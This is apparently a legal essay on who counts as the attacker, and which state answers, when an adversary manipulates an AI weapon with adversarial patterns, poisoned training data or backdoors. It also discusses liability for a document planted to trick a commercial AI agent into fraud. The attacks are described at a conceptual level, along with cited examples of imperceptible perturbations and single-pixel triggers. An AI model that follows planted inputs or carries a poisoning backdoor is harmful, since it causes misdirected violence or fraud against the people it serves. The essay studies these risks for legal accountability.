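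## When the manipulator counts as the attacker

The law's strictest duties for protecting civilians fall on whoever launches an attack. If Beta hands out patterned bags and Alpha's turret then shoots the villagers carrying them, each side can say that the other launched the attack, Alpha because it only switched on a turret that had always worked, and Beta because it only gave away bags. Lawyers have proposed several tests for deciding who launched it. Most of the tests give the same result when the manipulator wants civilians to die, but they give different results when the manipulator merely has reason to expect civilian deaths.

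### What depends on the label

Suppose Beta plans to make Alpha's tanks fire on each other in a town. Kwik writes that if this makes Beta the attacker, Beta has to confirm that the tanks will shoot at lawful targets, estimate whether the shooting would cause excessive harm to civilians, and do what it can to reduce that harm, for instance by waiting until few people are nearby. If Beta goes ahead despite expecting excessive harm, the attack is indiscriminate and the people responsible may be guilty of a war crime. If Beta is not the attacker, it does not have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain.

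Alpha cannot do this weighing for Beta, because it doesn't know that Beta is about to interfere. So if Beta sees its trick as only a countermeasure, nobody considers how many people are in the street. Kwik's post for the Lieber Institute describes a grey area in which both parties can plausibly deny that they had enough control over the system to take precautions. Each may also accuse the other afterwards of being the attacker.

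Whether Beta counts as the attacker matters less if Beta aims to kill the villagers. No precaution could make killing them lawful, and the basic rule of distinction forbids it even outside an attack. A prosecutor would still want to show that Beta was the attacker, because the grave breach consists of making civilians the object of an attack.

### The deployer as attacker

On the traditional view, a countermeasure is a ruse, and any violence that follows is attributed to the side whose weapon it was. Kwik compares this to a bomb that misses because of misdirection, which is still an attack by the side that dropped it. A 2013 manual on air and missile warfare from a Harvard research programme lists false electronic, optical and acoustic signals among lawful ruses, and Kwik thinks this describes adversarial inputs very well.

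As the attacker, the deployer has to allow for its enemy's foreseeable actions. An army that fielded badly poisoned weapons could therefore be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. Treating the deployer as the attacker is easy to apply as a rule because everyone knows in advance whose weapon it is. It also fits common intuitions about human soldiers. If a tank crew obeyed a fake radio order to fire on its own side and also killed several market-goers, Kwik expects that people would blame the crew's idiocy, not the enemy's lack of precautions.

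He doubts that people would react the same way if the "order" were a pair of patterned sunglasses. Unlike a crew that receives a strange order, a turret cannot question the pattern, and its owner may be unable to see that there is one.

The legal definition of an attack does not require the traditional answer either, because lawyers judge an attack by its effects. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, which analyzes hypothetical cases of states hacking each other's missiles, several states, including the United States, Norway and Switzerland, count foreseeable indirect effects as well as direct ones. One example is the death of intensive-care patients after a cyber operation cuts off a hospital's electricity. If harm caused through an enemy's power grid can count as an attack, harm caused through an enemy's turret presumably can too.

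### Control and intent in the Oslo Manual

The Oslo Manual of 2020 is an expert group's non-binding account of the law on several new military technologies. Under its Rule 45, a person who "wrests control" of a weapon system becomes responsible for how it is then used, according to the degree and duration of that control. For example, a hacker who flies an enemy drone for ten minutes would be responsible for how it is used during that time.

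A manipulator with patterned bags never gains that kind of control. The commentary on the rule also covers partial interference, however, and Kwik distinguishes three situations in it:

1. The manipulator knowingly or intentionally makes the system direct violence at a target, or a category of targets, of his choice.
2. The manipulator intends the system to strike civilians or other protected people and objects, or to strike indiscriminately.
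3. The manipulator does not intend indiscriminate strikes, but his interference foreseeably causes them.

A manipulator who chooses the targets or intends unlawful strikes takes over responsibility for the attack. If he only foresees indiscriminate fire, the attacker's duties apparently stay with the deployer, though the manipulator may breach his own duties to take constant care and to protect civilians under his control.

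The Manual also covers two enemies who struggle over a weapon until it crashes and harms civilians, where responsibility "may be impossible to attribute to either". CCDCOE reaches firmer conclusions about a similar case. One state launches a missile at a military target, the other tries to hack it in flight, and the missile comes down in a neighbourhood of the defending state. Investigators cannot work out who had control at the last moment when someone could have prevented the crash. In CCDCOE's analysis, the launch was an attack regardless of who had control at the end. The hack was not an attack, but the defender may still have breached its duty of care, because it could not assume that it would win the struggle. If it could predict that its hacking would put its own civilians at greater risk, it bears at least some of the responsibility.

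### Deflecting a weapon without choosing a target

The key idea in *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies* (Boothby, 2018) is the "parry", in which a defender redirects violence away from its intended object without deciding what it will hit instead. Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues that a defender who parries does not become the attacker, because he is not taking over the munition as his own weapon. A defender who can in effect decide what kind of thing the weapon will strike has done more than parry.

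Boothby returned to the subject in August 2026 in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy's missile and uses it to cause harm. He thinks merely deflecting the missile would be difficult to characterise as an attack, and expects many cases in between to be hard to classify. The question already matters in practice because both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war use electronic warfare to make missiles miss.

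Fooling a weapon's classifier with a pattern is usually an intermediate case, because the manipulator has not taken control of the weapon but may know very well what it will do.

CCDCOE's argument about motive counts against a lenient reading of the parry. Article 49 does not require a purpose to harm anyone, and such a requirement would give people who cause violence an easy excuse. In CCDCOE's view, it is enough that someone consciously launches an act knowing its violent effects. A defender who knew that a deflected missile would land on a school could not excuse himself by saying he only wanted it to land somewhere else. The argument is weaker against a defender who does not know where the missile will land.

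### Kwik's foreseeability test

Kwik's test is whether the manipulator could reasonably foresee violent harm. He applies it to each strategy a manipulator might pursue, and uses terms from criminal law to describe the manipulator's attitude. A manipulator acts "purposely" if they want the harm, "knowingly" if they are virtually certain of it, and "recklessly" if they suspect it is highly probable.

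| Strategy | Attitude to harming the deployer's forces | Attitude to harming civilians | Is it an attack by the manipulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system fire on its own side (military false positive) | Purposely | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Yes |
| Make it fire on civilians (civilian false positive) | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Purposely | Yes |
| Make it waste its fire on anything (agnostic false positive) | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Knowingly, recklessly or none | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
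| Make it overlook real targets (false negative) | None | None | No, though a broad view would include serious damage to military capacity |
| Make it less accurate in general (random drop) | Recklessly or none | Recklessly or none | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

A manipulator who directly intends violence counts as the attacker, even if the attack fails or is intercepted. If he doesn't care what the system hits, he counts as the attacker if he could foresee harm to either soldiers or civilians. He need not have been able to predict how the shots would be divided between them.

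False negatives are the main exception, since they make a weapon less violent. States disagree about whether an operation that disables something without physically damaging it can be an attack. CCDCOE lists Denmark, Israel and Peru among those that consider only physical damage, and France, Germany and Japan among those that also consider loss of function. On the wider view, a pattern that blinded Alpha's turret might count as an attack. Kwik thinks this disagreement matters little, because blinding a turret adds hardly any risk for civilians and the manipulator could easily meet an attacker's duties.

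Kwik and the Oslo Manual both count a manipulator as the attacker if he chooses the targets or intends to have civilians shot. Unlike the Manual, Kwik also counts a manipulator who merely foresees that the system will fire indiscriminately. He argues that the deployer, however careful, often cannot detect the manipulation in time, so giving the attacker's duties to the deployer alone would place them on the one party unable to carry them out.

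A further argument for Kwik's position comes from the Oslo Manual's general definition of an attack, which CCDCOE notes already covers acts reasonably expected to cause death, injury or damage. It is hard to see why that expectation should be enough for an operation that causes harm directly but not for one that works through an enemy's weapon.

How certain the harm has to be is unsettled. Kwik also concedes that his test depends on the manipulator's state of mind, which outsiders can seldom establish. He responds that the design of a trick is evidence of its purpose. A backdoor, for instance, gives the manipulator such close control over what happens and when that they almost certainly wanted the result. He also says the test is mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know their duties before they act. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the test least useful against a manipulator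 who plans to frame somebody.

### Three versions of the turret case

In the first version, Beta designs the bags so that the turret will shoot the villagers who carry them. In the second, Beta wants to move a column of vehicles past the turret, so it puts up banners along a crowded street that make the turret detect tanks everywhere and waste its ammunition. Beta does not care whether the shots hit walls or people. In the third, Beta makes the turret quicker to open fire by slipping altered examples into the data for its next update. A month later, Alpha installs the update, and the turret shoots a family in a place Beta had never heard of.

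The table shows which side each test treats as the attacker.

| Test | Bags meant for villagers | Decoys in a crowded street | Data poisoned a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional view | Alpha | Alpha | Alpha |
| Oslo Manual | Beta | Beta if it intended indiscriminate fire, otherwise Alpha | Alpha, unless Beta intended unlawful strikes |
| Boothby's parry | Beta | Probably Alpha | Probably Alpha |
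| Kwik's foreseeability test | Beta | Beta | Probably Alpha |

In the case of the bags, everyone except a strict traditionalist can easily count Beta as the attacker. Beta chose the victims, so it did more than deflect an attack, and it wanted them shot. Even a strict traditionalist would not excuse Beta, because a ruse may not break other rules of international humanitarian law (IHL).

The tests treat the decoys differently. Beta has diverted the turret's fire from its vehicles without choosing another target, which sounds like a parry. Under the Oslo Manual, the result depends on whether Beta intended indiscriminate fire or only foresaw it, and an officer who says "I just wanted it to run out of ammunition" would be hard to contradict. Under Kwik's test, Beta is the attacker whatever it intended, because anyone who makes a gun detect tanks in a crowded street can foresee that it will hit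 people. Beta should therefore have looked for a street with fewer people, and given up the plan if the expected harm was excessive. Placing the same banners in an open field might not be an attack.

Kwik's test seems the best of the four here, because only Beta knows when and where the turret will start firing. Other duties would already forbid Beta from causing an obvious rampage, but treating Beta as the attacker adds protection in less extreme cases, such as a street with a handful of people in it, where someone has to weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage.

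Kwik, who discusses a very similar example, finds the poisoned data a harder case. He thinks the harm is probably too abstract to be foreseeable, because it depends on where and how the deployer later decides to use the system. Beta cannot sensibly estimate civilian harm for a battle that nobody has planned. Beta may have breached its duty of constant care, but the attacker's duties stay with Alpha, which has had a month to test the update. Kwik therefore considers poisoning less likely than other tricks to count as an attack. He considers backdoors the most likely, because they let the manipulator pick when the harm occurs.

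Either of two changes to the facts would probably reverse the result. If Beta knew that the update was meant for turrets beside a market, it could foresee who would be shot. Kwik makes a similar point about a weapon that protects convoys from ambushes, arguing that anyone who makes it less accurate in towns can expect civilian deaths. And if Beta poisoned the data because it wanted Alpha's turret to kill civilians at some point, its purpose would place it in the second row of Kwik's table, where the manipulator is always the attacker. A manipulator who set out to frame Alpha for a massacre therefore could not rely on the month's delay. Alpha would have to prove the purpose, though, and altered training data is much weaker evidence of it than a bag that turns its carrier into a target.

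Kwik's post for the Lieber Institute describes two kinds of system that are hard to judge by his test. In a decentralised swarm of drones, a few hostile units that send false messages could have chaotic effects that neither side can predict, so the test is inconclusive. With a system that advises a human officer, the manipulator does not cause the harm directly. Whether he could foresee the harm depends on whether the officer would fall for the bad advice, and it may also matter whether the officer acted reasonably in following it.

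### The false reports of 1944

Kwik illustrates diverted fire with a wartime British deception. If he means the reports about Germany's flying bombs, the history is more complicated. *London under attack* (Burri, 2016) reconstructs that episode from government files.

In June 1944, Germany began to bombard London with its V-weapons, early guided missiles that were not yet accurate. German engineers needed to know where the missiles were landing and asked their spies in London, many of whom were by then working for Britain. The British thought the target was Charing Cross station in the centre of the city. The missiles were falling short, landing on average about four miles to the south-east, in Dulwich.

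Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee that organised home defence, proposed that the double agents select their reports to suggest the missiles were overshooting. The Germans would then shorten the range, and the average point of impact would move about six miles further out. Officials estimated that this would save 1,600 lives a month compared with leading the Germans to believe they were on target, and 2,200 compared with informing them accurately. *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, Burri's later article on the episode, adds that deaths would probably have risen in some areas of south London, though by less than they fell in the centre.

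The military chiefs supported the plan to steer the bombs towards chosen suburbs, but ministers turned it down because they did not think it was for the government to authorise heavier casualties in particular districts. They told the deception staff to use misleading reports to confuse the enemy instead.

The Protocol did not exist in 1944, but today's tests can still be applied to the two plans. On the traditional view, Germany was the attacker throughout. The ministers' policy of confusion is a nearly pure parry, because it left where the bombs fell to chance. Stewart's plan is closer to choosing a target, because it would have diverted the bombs to a known area. Kwik's test, applied literally, would make both plans attacks. Burri points out that confusion also risked the lives of people who might otherwise have been safe, so deaths were foreseeable under either plan.

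This result is awkward for Kwik. If Stewart's plan was an attack, it was an attack on residential suburbs, and the law of attack weighs civilian harm only against military advantage, not against civilians saved elsewhere. CCDCOE considers a commander who diverts his own missile from an occupied house to an empty car park, and concludes that he appears to have attacked a civilian object unlawfully, because saving civilians does not turn the car park into a military objective. CCDCOE admits that this looks undesirable and suggests that the law may need a defence for such cases. Burri thinks Stewart's plan was the morally better choice, and a legal test that condemned it would need a similar defence.

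### When the manipulator's own people are hit

The British plans might not count as attacks for another reason. Article 49 defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", and CCDCOE takes this to exclude violence against people under one's own control. If a defender sends a missile back into a neighbourhood of the state that fired it, that is a new attack. Van Benthem (2021) reaches the same conclusion in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*. If the defender sends the missile into one of its own neighbourhoods, CCDCOE does not regard this as an attack and looks to human rights law instead.

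One of CCDCOE's invented cases comes very close to framing. A state relying on poor intelligence fires a missile at a civilian neighbourhood that it believes is a military target. The defenders, unaware of the mistake, hack the missile and redirect it slightly, towards the same neighbourhood, because their commander wants to accuse the other side of a war crime. The missile kills or injures many civilians under the defenders' own control.

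CCDCOE concludes that the defenders did not launch an attack, although they clearly violated their own people's right to life. The state that fired the missile may not have breached its duty of precaution. It checked its target badly, but the redirection caused the deaths, and some scholars suggest that a failure to take precautions is a breach only if it leads to harm. The two states could therefore have killed a street full of people without either breaching an attacker's duty to take precautions.

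On CCDCOE's reading, whether Beta's trick with the turret counts as an attack would depend on who controls the village. If Alpha is occupying it, as in Kwik's story of the turtles, the villagers are under Alpha's control, so the trick is directed against the adversary even if the villagers are Beta's citizens. If the village is on Beta's side of the front line, within range of Alpha's turret, the bags would not be an attack. Kwik's table does not make this distinction, which seems a point in its favour, at least when the manipulator wants civilians to die. A commander who sacrifices his own villagers to discredit an enemy should not have lighter duties than one who sacrifices the enemy's.

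### What the deployer still owes

Even if Beta is the attacker, Alpha still has general duties of constant care and protection in how it runs its turret. Kwik applies these duties to the danger that an enemy will compromise a party's weapons. Alpha therefore has to monitor the turret, step in if it begins to endanger civilians in unexpected ways, and make it resistant to manipulation in general.

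Boothby argues, in a passage Kwik quotes, that a deployer must do everything feasible to keep its systems robust against "the kinds of known cyber interference" that would make them indiscriminate. Because the duty is limited to "known" interference, Alpha has to prepare for tricks that a competent army would have heard of and could identify, but not for every pattern someone might later invent.

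In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) see no patch that would prevent input manipulation or poisoning, because both exploit inherent weaknesses of deep learning, the method behind most current image recognition. They would still require states to do their best to protect against these attacks, and to keep a human in a position to stop the machine.

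How far the present law requires this is less certain. CCDCOE thinks the duty to take feasible precautions could include securing a missile against hackers, but finds no explicit state practice or statements of legal opinion supporting that view.

Before a state deploys a new weapon such as the turret, Article 36 of the Protocol requires it to review whether the weapon would be lawful. In Kwik's comparison, a deployer that recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data has probably breached its duties of review and care, but one that takes every reasonable step and still misses a sophisticated backdoor may not have. A commander in the field is entitled to trust the review, but must watch for signs that the enemy has compromised the weapon.

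Alpha may have had no way of knowing about the bags that morning. But once the turret has shot a dozen shoppers, Alpha knows something is wrong. If it leaves the turret running while it investigates, it will find it much harder to blame Beta for later shootings.

Beta's breach does not release Alpha from any of this. Kwik compares the situation to human shields. If one side hides its soldiers behind civilians, the other still may not launch a disproportionate attack and blame the excess deaths on the side that put the civilians there.

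### Fragile weapons and invisible patterns

One objection to making the manipulator responsible is that it rewards armies for fielding bad weapons. Kwik acknowledges the argument that a deployer should never have fielded a system so vulnerable to countermeasures. His own test strengthens the objection, because the more notorious a weapon is for misfiring, the more easily its enemy can foresee that a trick will end in deaths, and so the more readily the enemy counts as the attacker. If Alpha's turret were known to shoot wildly whenever it saw a certain kind of camouflage net, Beta's soldiers would have to think about bystanders each time they tried to hide. A cautious Beta might have to give up an ordinary defensive measure because Alpha had bought a poor turret.

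The deployer's continuing duties answer much of this objection. If a flaw is so well known that Beta could foresee the result, Alpha normally could too, so Alpha would be in breach for leaving the turret switched on. The objection is strongest where only Beta's breach can be proved, or where courts treat the attacker as the only party worth pursuing.

The opposite objection is that leaving responsibility with the deployer is pointless when nobody could have noticed the trick. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers altered images by an average of about 0.0065, far too little for a person to see, and a classifier got every one of them wrong. In another, a single added pixel triggered a backdoor. Tencent showed in 2019 that a hidden pattern in a roadside screen's broadcast could set off the windscreen wipers of passing Tesla cars. If Beta used something similar against a turret, even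 Alpha's most diligent officer could miss it.

A person could still see the mistake even though nobody can see the pattern. Amoroso and colleagues observe that the tiny changes that fool a machine would never make a human operator mistake a school bus for an ostrich. An operator who looked at the villagers would see people with shopping bags. Alpha could have prevented the massacre, without knowing anything about patterns, by having someone look before the turret fired. This weakens its claim that the harm was unavoidable.

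A human check can also fail. Amoroso and colleagues describe a study in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still recognised the truck, but the software meant to explain its answer pointed only to the cloudy sky in the background. An operator who relied on such explanations instead of looking at the street could approve the wrong shot or lose confidence in a correct one.

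Both objections assume that a shooting has only one attacker, but CCDCOE treats the launch of a missile and its redirection back at the enemy as separate attacks. By the same reasoning, Alpha could be attacking when its turret opens fire, and Beta when it hands out the bags or puts up the banners. Each would then have to take whatever precautions were feasible for it. Alpha could test the turret, watch it and shut it down, while Beta could choose an empty street or not use the trick. Kwik generally writes of responsibility transferring from one side to the other. That gives an officer clearer instructions, but treating both sides as attackers would prevent either from dropping its precautions by blaming the other.

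## Whether a state answers for a system that was manipulated

The turret cases take place during a war, but a manipulated system could also open fire in peacetime, on a state that has no dispute with its owner. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence, with Security Council authorisation, or with the consent of the state where the force is used. On the ICRC's reasoning, a mistaken strike does not start an armed conflict, but it may still breach the Charter, and the state it hits may shoot back.

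### The poisoned fleet

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former legal adviser to the US National Security Council, analyses a hypothetical case of this kind. State A builds a fleet of armed autonomous underwater vehicles to defend it against attacks and imminent threats. State B poisons their training data so that they misperceive threats. B knows that the vehicles may then fire at harmless objects, but does not necessarily intend this. The vehicles mistake a 1,000-passenger cruise ship from neighbouring State C for a naval vessel about to attack, and launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory. In another version, B hacks the vehicles after A has finished testing them and changes how they work.

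Deeks's other two scenarios have no manipulator. In one, State A's vehicles malfunction and sink two of State B's warships passing lawfully through A's coastal waters. In the other, A's vehicles probe B's vehicles with sonar, and B's vehicles jam it. A's vehicles then fire warning shots and B's vehicles sink them, although neither state wanted a fight.

A, B and C in Deeks's scenario correspond to Alpha, Beta and the neutral state, Gamma, in the turret example. The scenario becomes a case of framing if Beta poisons the data so that Gamma will blame Alpha.

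### Whether the strike is Alpha's act

A state is responsible for a wrong only if the conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Under those Articles, whatever a state's armed forces do in their official role is the state's conduct. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough to make an attack the state's conduct when a machine chose the target.

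In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a breach can be attributed to a state only if a human act or omission helped cause it. An operator who has two seconds to cancel a shot has little influence, so Boutin looks to the officials who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. She has doubts only about hypothetical future systems so independent that no human decision is closely enough linked to what they do. Even then, she thinks a state could be responsible if the law treated the system as its agent, though she dislikes the implication that machines have agency. She concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

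Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, thinks it is a mistake to search for a causal link. She sees an autonomous weapon as a tool, so if a state's forces use one in an attack, any unintended strikes are the state's acts, "whatever their cause". She also finds Boutin's distinction between nearly and fully autonomous weapons hard to defend, because if a decision to deploy is enough to make a nearly autonomous weapon's strikes the state's acts, it should be enough for a fully autonomous one. She worries that states would otherwise blame strikes on software that nobody can explain.

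Neither Gaeta nor Boutin builds the argument around a hostile third state. Poisoned data should make no difference to attribution on Gaeta's view, because Alpha's navy still put the vehicles to sea. Boutin's view probably leads to the same result, but it lets Alpha argue that Beta's tampering, rather than its own decision, caused the strike. The answer could change if Beta's officers took over a vehicle and aimed it themselves, as with the hijacked turret. Deeks suggests that Beta has in effect hijacked Alpha's system, a description that fits better if Beta reprograms the vehicles at sea than if it only adds bad examples to a dataset.

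*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* also argues that the state remains responsible, through the commander who authorises the weapon's use. It says the real difficulty is the law's unclear treatment of mistakes, a problem much older than AI.

### Whether Alpha had to intend it

Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) distinguishes three ways of reading an intention requirement into Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and rejects them all in favour of a fourth view. These views give different answers if one state, Alpha, sends a drone against another, Beta, and Beta tricks the drone into hitting a third state, Gamma.

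| Reading | What the state must have intended | Can Alpha have breached Article 2(4) against Gamma? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | To hit the target that it hit | No |
| Hostile intent | To use force against the state that it hit | No |
| General intent | To use force against somebody | Yes |
| Objective responsibility (Buchan's view) | Nothing | Yes, if it caused the harm in the legal sense |

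The underwater fleet is harder to classify because Alpha didn't send it against anyone in particular. General intent does not cover a missile that launches because of a technical fault, but Alpha built these vehicles to fire when they detected a threat.

Most of the few writers on the subject favour requiring hostile intent. They rely heavily on a 1999 incident in which a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. China protested furiously but did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. These statements suggest that intent is not required, but none of the three states named Article 2(4), so either side can cite the incident as support.

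The evidence from 1988 is just as mixed. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter. Iran argued that even a genuine mistake would not have made the act lawful. Deeks points out that the United States suggested that it would, and that Britain, France, Japan and several other states seemed to agree with the United States.

Recent statements about cyber operations give Buchan better support. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", which suggests that intention is not essential. He also argues that a state's intentions are very hard to prove. Deeks's scenario shows another problem with requiring hostile intent. Beta knew that missiles might hit somebody but did not aim them at Gamma, and Alpha did not aim at anyone. Both states could therefore avoid a finding that they unlawfully used force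 against Gamma, even though missiles hit it.

### How careful Alpha had to be

Deeks finds very little law on how much care a state must take to avoid using force in self-defence by mistake. Only a few scholars have considered the question, and she found no work on the standard for autonomous systems. One could read the Charter as imposing strict liability, so that every mistaken use of force is a breach. She tentatively prefers a baseline of good faith and objective reasonableness, under which Alpha must honestly believe that its system is safe and have adequate grounds for that belief.

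A reasonable state, on her account, would do at least the following:

- train the system on enough data of good quality
- test it during development and again in realistic conditions, including against the kinds of autonomous system it might meet
- make sure that it uses force only when necessary and in proportion to the threat
- review whether the weapon and its planned operations comply with IHL.

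She would add further checks because these systems are new and the stakes are high. Alpha should demand very high confidence in the system's performance, pay friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against an adversarial system before deployment. If states think these checks go beyond what is reasonable, she proposes that they adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that includes them.

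The timing of the tampering then matters a great deal. If Beta poisoned the data before Alpha's weapons review, Alpha is probably responsible, provided a reasonable state would have secured the data and run tests that exposed the problem. If Beta struck after the tests and Alpha had reasonable protection against hackers, Alpha has a much better defence. Deeks would also ask whether the vehicles could disable themselves after a hack.

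Alpha might also plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to obey the law. The excuse fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Some lawyers would say anyone who deploys autonomous weapons accepts the risk of hacking. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the conditions, and she does not think an honest and reasonable mistake excuses an attack on civilians under IHL either. Coercion is another possible plea, but it fits badly because Alpha did not know Beta was interfering.

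Buchan assesses Alpha's conduct with a different, two-part test. Alpha is a factual cause if the strike would not have happened without its decision to deploy, which is easy to show. It is a legal cause only if a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen the use of force. A third party's trick breaks the chain of causation if it was not reasonably foreseeable, for example because the system had passed thorough tests and resisted similar tricks on earlier deployments. Alpha would be responsible if it redeployed vehicles that had already misidentified ships after tampering.

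In principle this is stricter than Deeks's baseline, because a state that takes every reasonable precaution is still responsible for harm it could foresee. Buchan gives the example of a computer virus that a state carefully confines to one nuclear facility but that escapes through a technician's mistake. He is more lenient about manipulated weapons, because he treats the manipulation as unforeseeable if the state has tested and secured them well. A careful Alpha would therefore probably avoid responsibility under either test.

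Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, would give Alpha less room to avoid responsibility. He argues that data poisoning and adversarial inputs are well documented, so a state that fails to guard against them can rarely call them unforeseeable. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. He is right about poisoning in general, but it is less clear that a state that can foresee poisoning can also foresee a strike on a neighbour's cruise ship. If foreseeing the general risk were enough for courts, Alpha would be liable for almost any successful manipulation, and Beta could be confident of making Alpha liable by tricking its system.

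Even if the strike was not an unlawful use of force by Alpha, Alpha may have broken a separate duty. Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that states must exercise due diligence to prevent, stop and redress harm from AI, whoever causes it. One basis is the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Coco and Dias extend this to harm that the state should have known about. If Alpha learned that someone had tampered with the fleet but kept it armed, it would be difficult to call Alpha diligent.

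### Whether Beta has used force

Beta fired nothing, and Deeks thinks few lawyers would call the poisoning itself a use of force. The argument that it was one is stronger if Beta could foresee that the vehicles would launch missiles. Otherwise, she sees only a breach of the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, and the victim of that breach is Alpha, not Gamma.

Buchan is firmer about manipulation at the moment of use. If Beta makes an armed drone misidentify its target, any reasonable state would expect force to follow, so Beta is a legal cause of that force. If Beta only jams the drone's radio and the drone unexpectedly crashes into a village, Beta may not be a legal cause of the crash. If Beta wanted to frame Alpha, it could hardly claim that it didn't expect the harm, because its plan depended on the missiles landing.

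Alpha and Beta can both be responsible, so proving that Beta was involved does not automatically clear Alpha. When several states are responsible for the same wrong, the Commission's Articles let the injured state pursue each of them, as long as its total compensation does not exceed its loss.

### What Gamma may do

In the first hour, Gamma knows only that Alpha's vehicles have fired on it. It may use force in self-defence against an armed attack if the force is necessary, proportionate and sufficiently immediate. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would judge its decision by the information available at the time. Applied to this case, these rules suggest that Gamma's options change as it learns more:

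- **Missiles are still arriving.** Gamma may shoot them down and, if necessary, destroy the vehicles launching them. It would struggle to justify bombing an unrelated base.
- **The firing has stopped, but Alpha has not explained it.** Gamma may put its forces on alert and demand that Alpha shut down the fleet. It may use force only if it reasonably believes that more attacks are coming, because self-defence does not include punishment.
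- **Alpha has shut down the fleet and shown credible evidence of tampering.** Deeks thinks that Gamma should then regard force against Alpha as unnecessary. It can still seek compensation if Alpha was careless.
- **The evidence points to Beta.** Gamma may demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are non-forcible steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement. To use force, it would need to show that Beta's manipulation amounted to an armed attack and that force was still necessary.

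Gamma can make an honest mistake too. If reasonable mistakes are lawful, a careful Alpha and a careful Gamma could sink each other's ships without either breaking the Charter, and Beta would get the war it wanted. If mistakes are no excuse, Gamma may be in breach for returning fire even though it had good reason to think Alpha was attacking.

Estonia has faced a milder version of this problem. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that six of the drones fell on Estonian territory and one hit a power station's chimney. Ukraine denies deliberately routing the drones through Estonia, and nothing found in the wreckage has contradicted that denial. Human error is one possible cause, and the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal mentions Russian electronic warfare as another. If Russian jamming diverted the drones, Ukraine would be in Alpha's position,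 Russia in Beta's and Estonia in Gamma's.

Estonia has not treated the drones as an attack. Its foreign minister called them an acceptable price for Russia's defeat, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews. Under Buchan's reading, neither merely entering another state's airspace nor causing very minor damage is a use of force. But Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, describe NATO scrambling jets in November and growing concern that the war is spilling over. Estonia is also a friend of Ukraine. If Gamma already distrusted Alpha, it would be less inclined than Estonia to wait for an explanation.

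Deeks hopes that agreement on a standard of care would make such reactions more predictable. Alpha would know which test results and security records to keep, and Gamma would know what to ask for. She places the burden of proof on Alpha, which would have to contact Gamma immediately and might have to share forensic data. Alpha's generals may resist sharing the data, because records that prove tampering could also show others how to repeat it. A standard also would not help much while missiles were in the air.

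Compensation without blame could make it easier for Gamma to hold back. Deeks notes that a state may owe payment even for a reasonable error, though lawyers dispute this. Boutin raises the possibility of strict liability for military AI, like the regime for hazardous activities that damage the environment, but says this would require new rules. Alpha could then pay for the cruise ship without admitting aggression. But Beta could cost Alpha money whenever it found a new way to manipulate Alpha's system, unless Alpha could prove Beta's part and recover the payment.

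## Dividing liability outside war

Outside war, firms may not legally deceive each other, so a manipulator who frames a wholesaler has usually broken the law. But nobody may ever find him, and the dairy that shipped its cheese to a stranger's warehouse wants its money now. Franklin and colleagues see an accountability gap here, because it is unclear how the agent's operator, the model's developer and the owner of the website that carried the trap should share liability when a manipulated agent commits a financial crime. Existing rules fill more of this gap than one might expect, but how they divide liability depends on the kind of claim the victim brings.

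### Crimes committed through an agent

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who gets an innocent human to carry out a crime is guilty as if he had done it himself. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the poison to reach the baby that way. Someone who plants a document for an AI agent cannot predict every step either, and the case suggests that this is no defence if the harm he intended occurs.

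The doctrine strictly requires a human go-between, but a court can reach much the same result by treating an AI agent as a tool. If a manager at the wholesaler approved the cheese order in good faith, she would be an innocent agent in the traditional sense. If she noticed the strange delivery address and approved the order for a share of the cheese, she would be an accomplice.

The cheese order is therefore a fairly ordinary fraud by the manipulator. The wholesaler did not intend to deceive anyone, so it did not commit fraud.

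Legislators have already had to decide whether anyone can defraud a machine, and lawyers still disagree over a similar question about perfidy. Fraud traditionally required deceiving a person. Germany created a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986, and England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a device that responds without human intervention. Both countries' legislators wrote new provisions instead of relying on courts to extend the old ones, which gives some support to those who think the perfidy rule needs an amendment.

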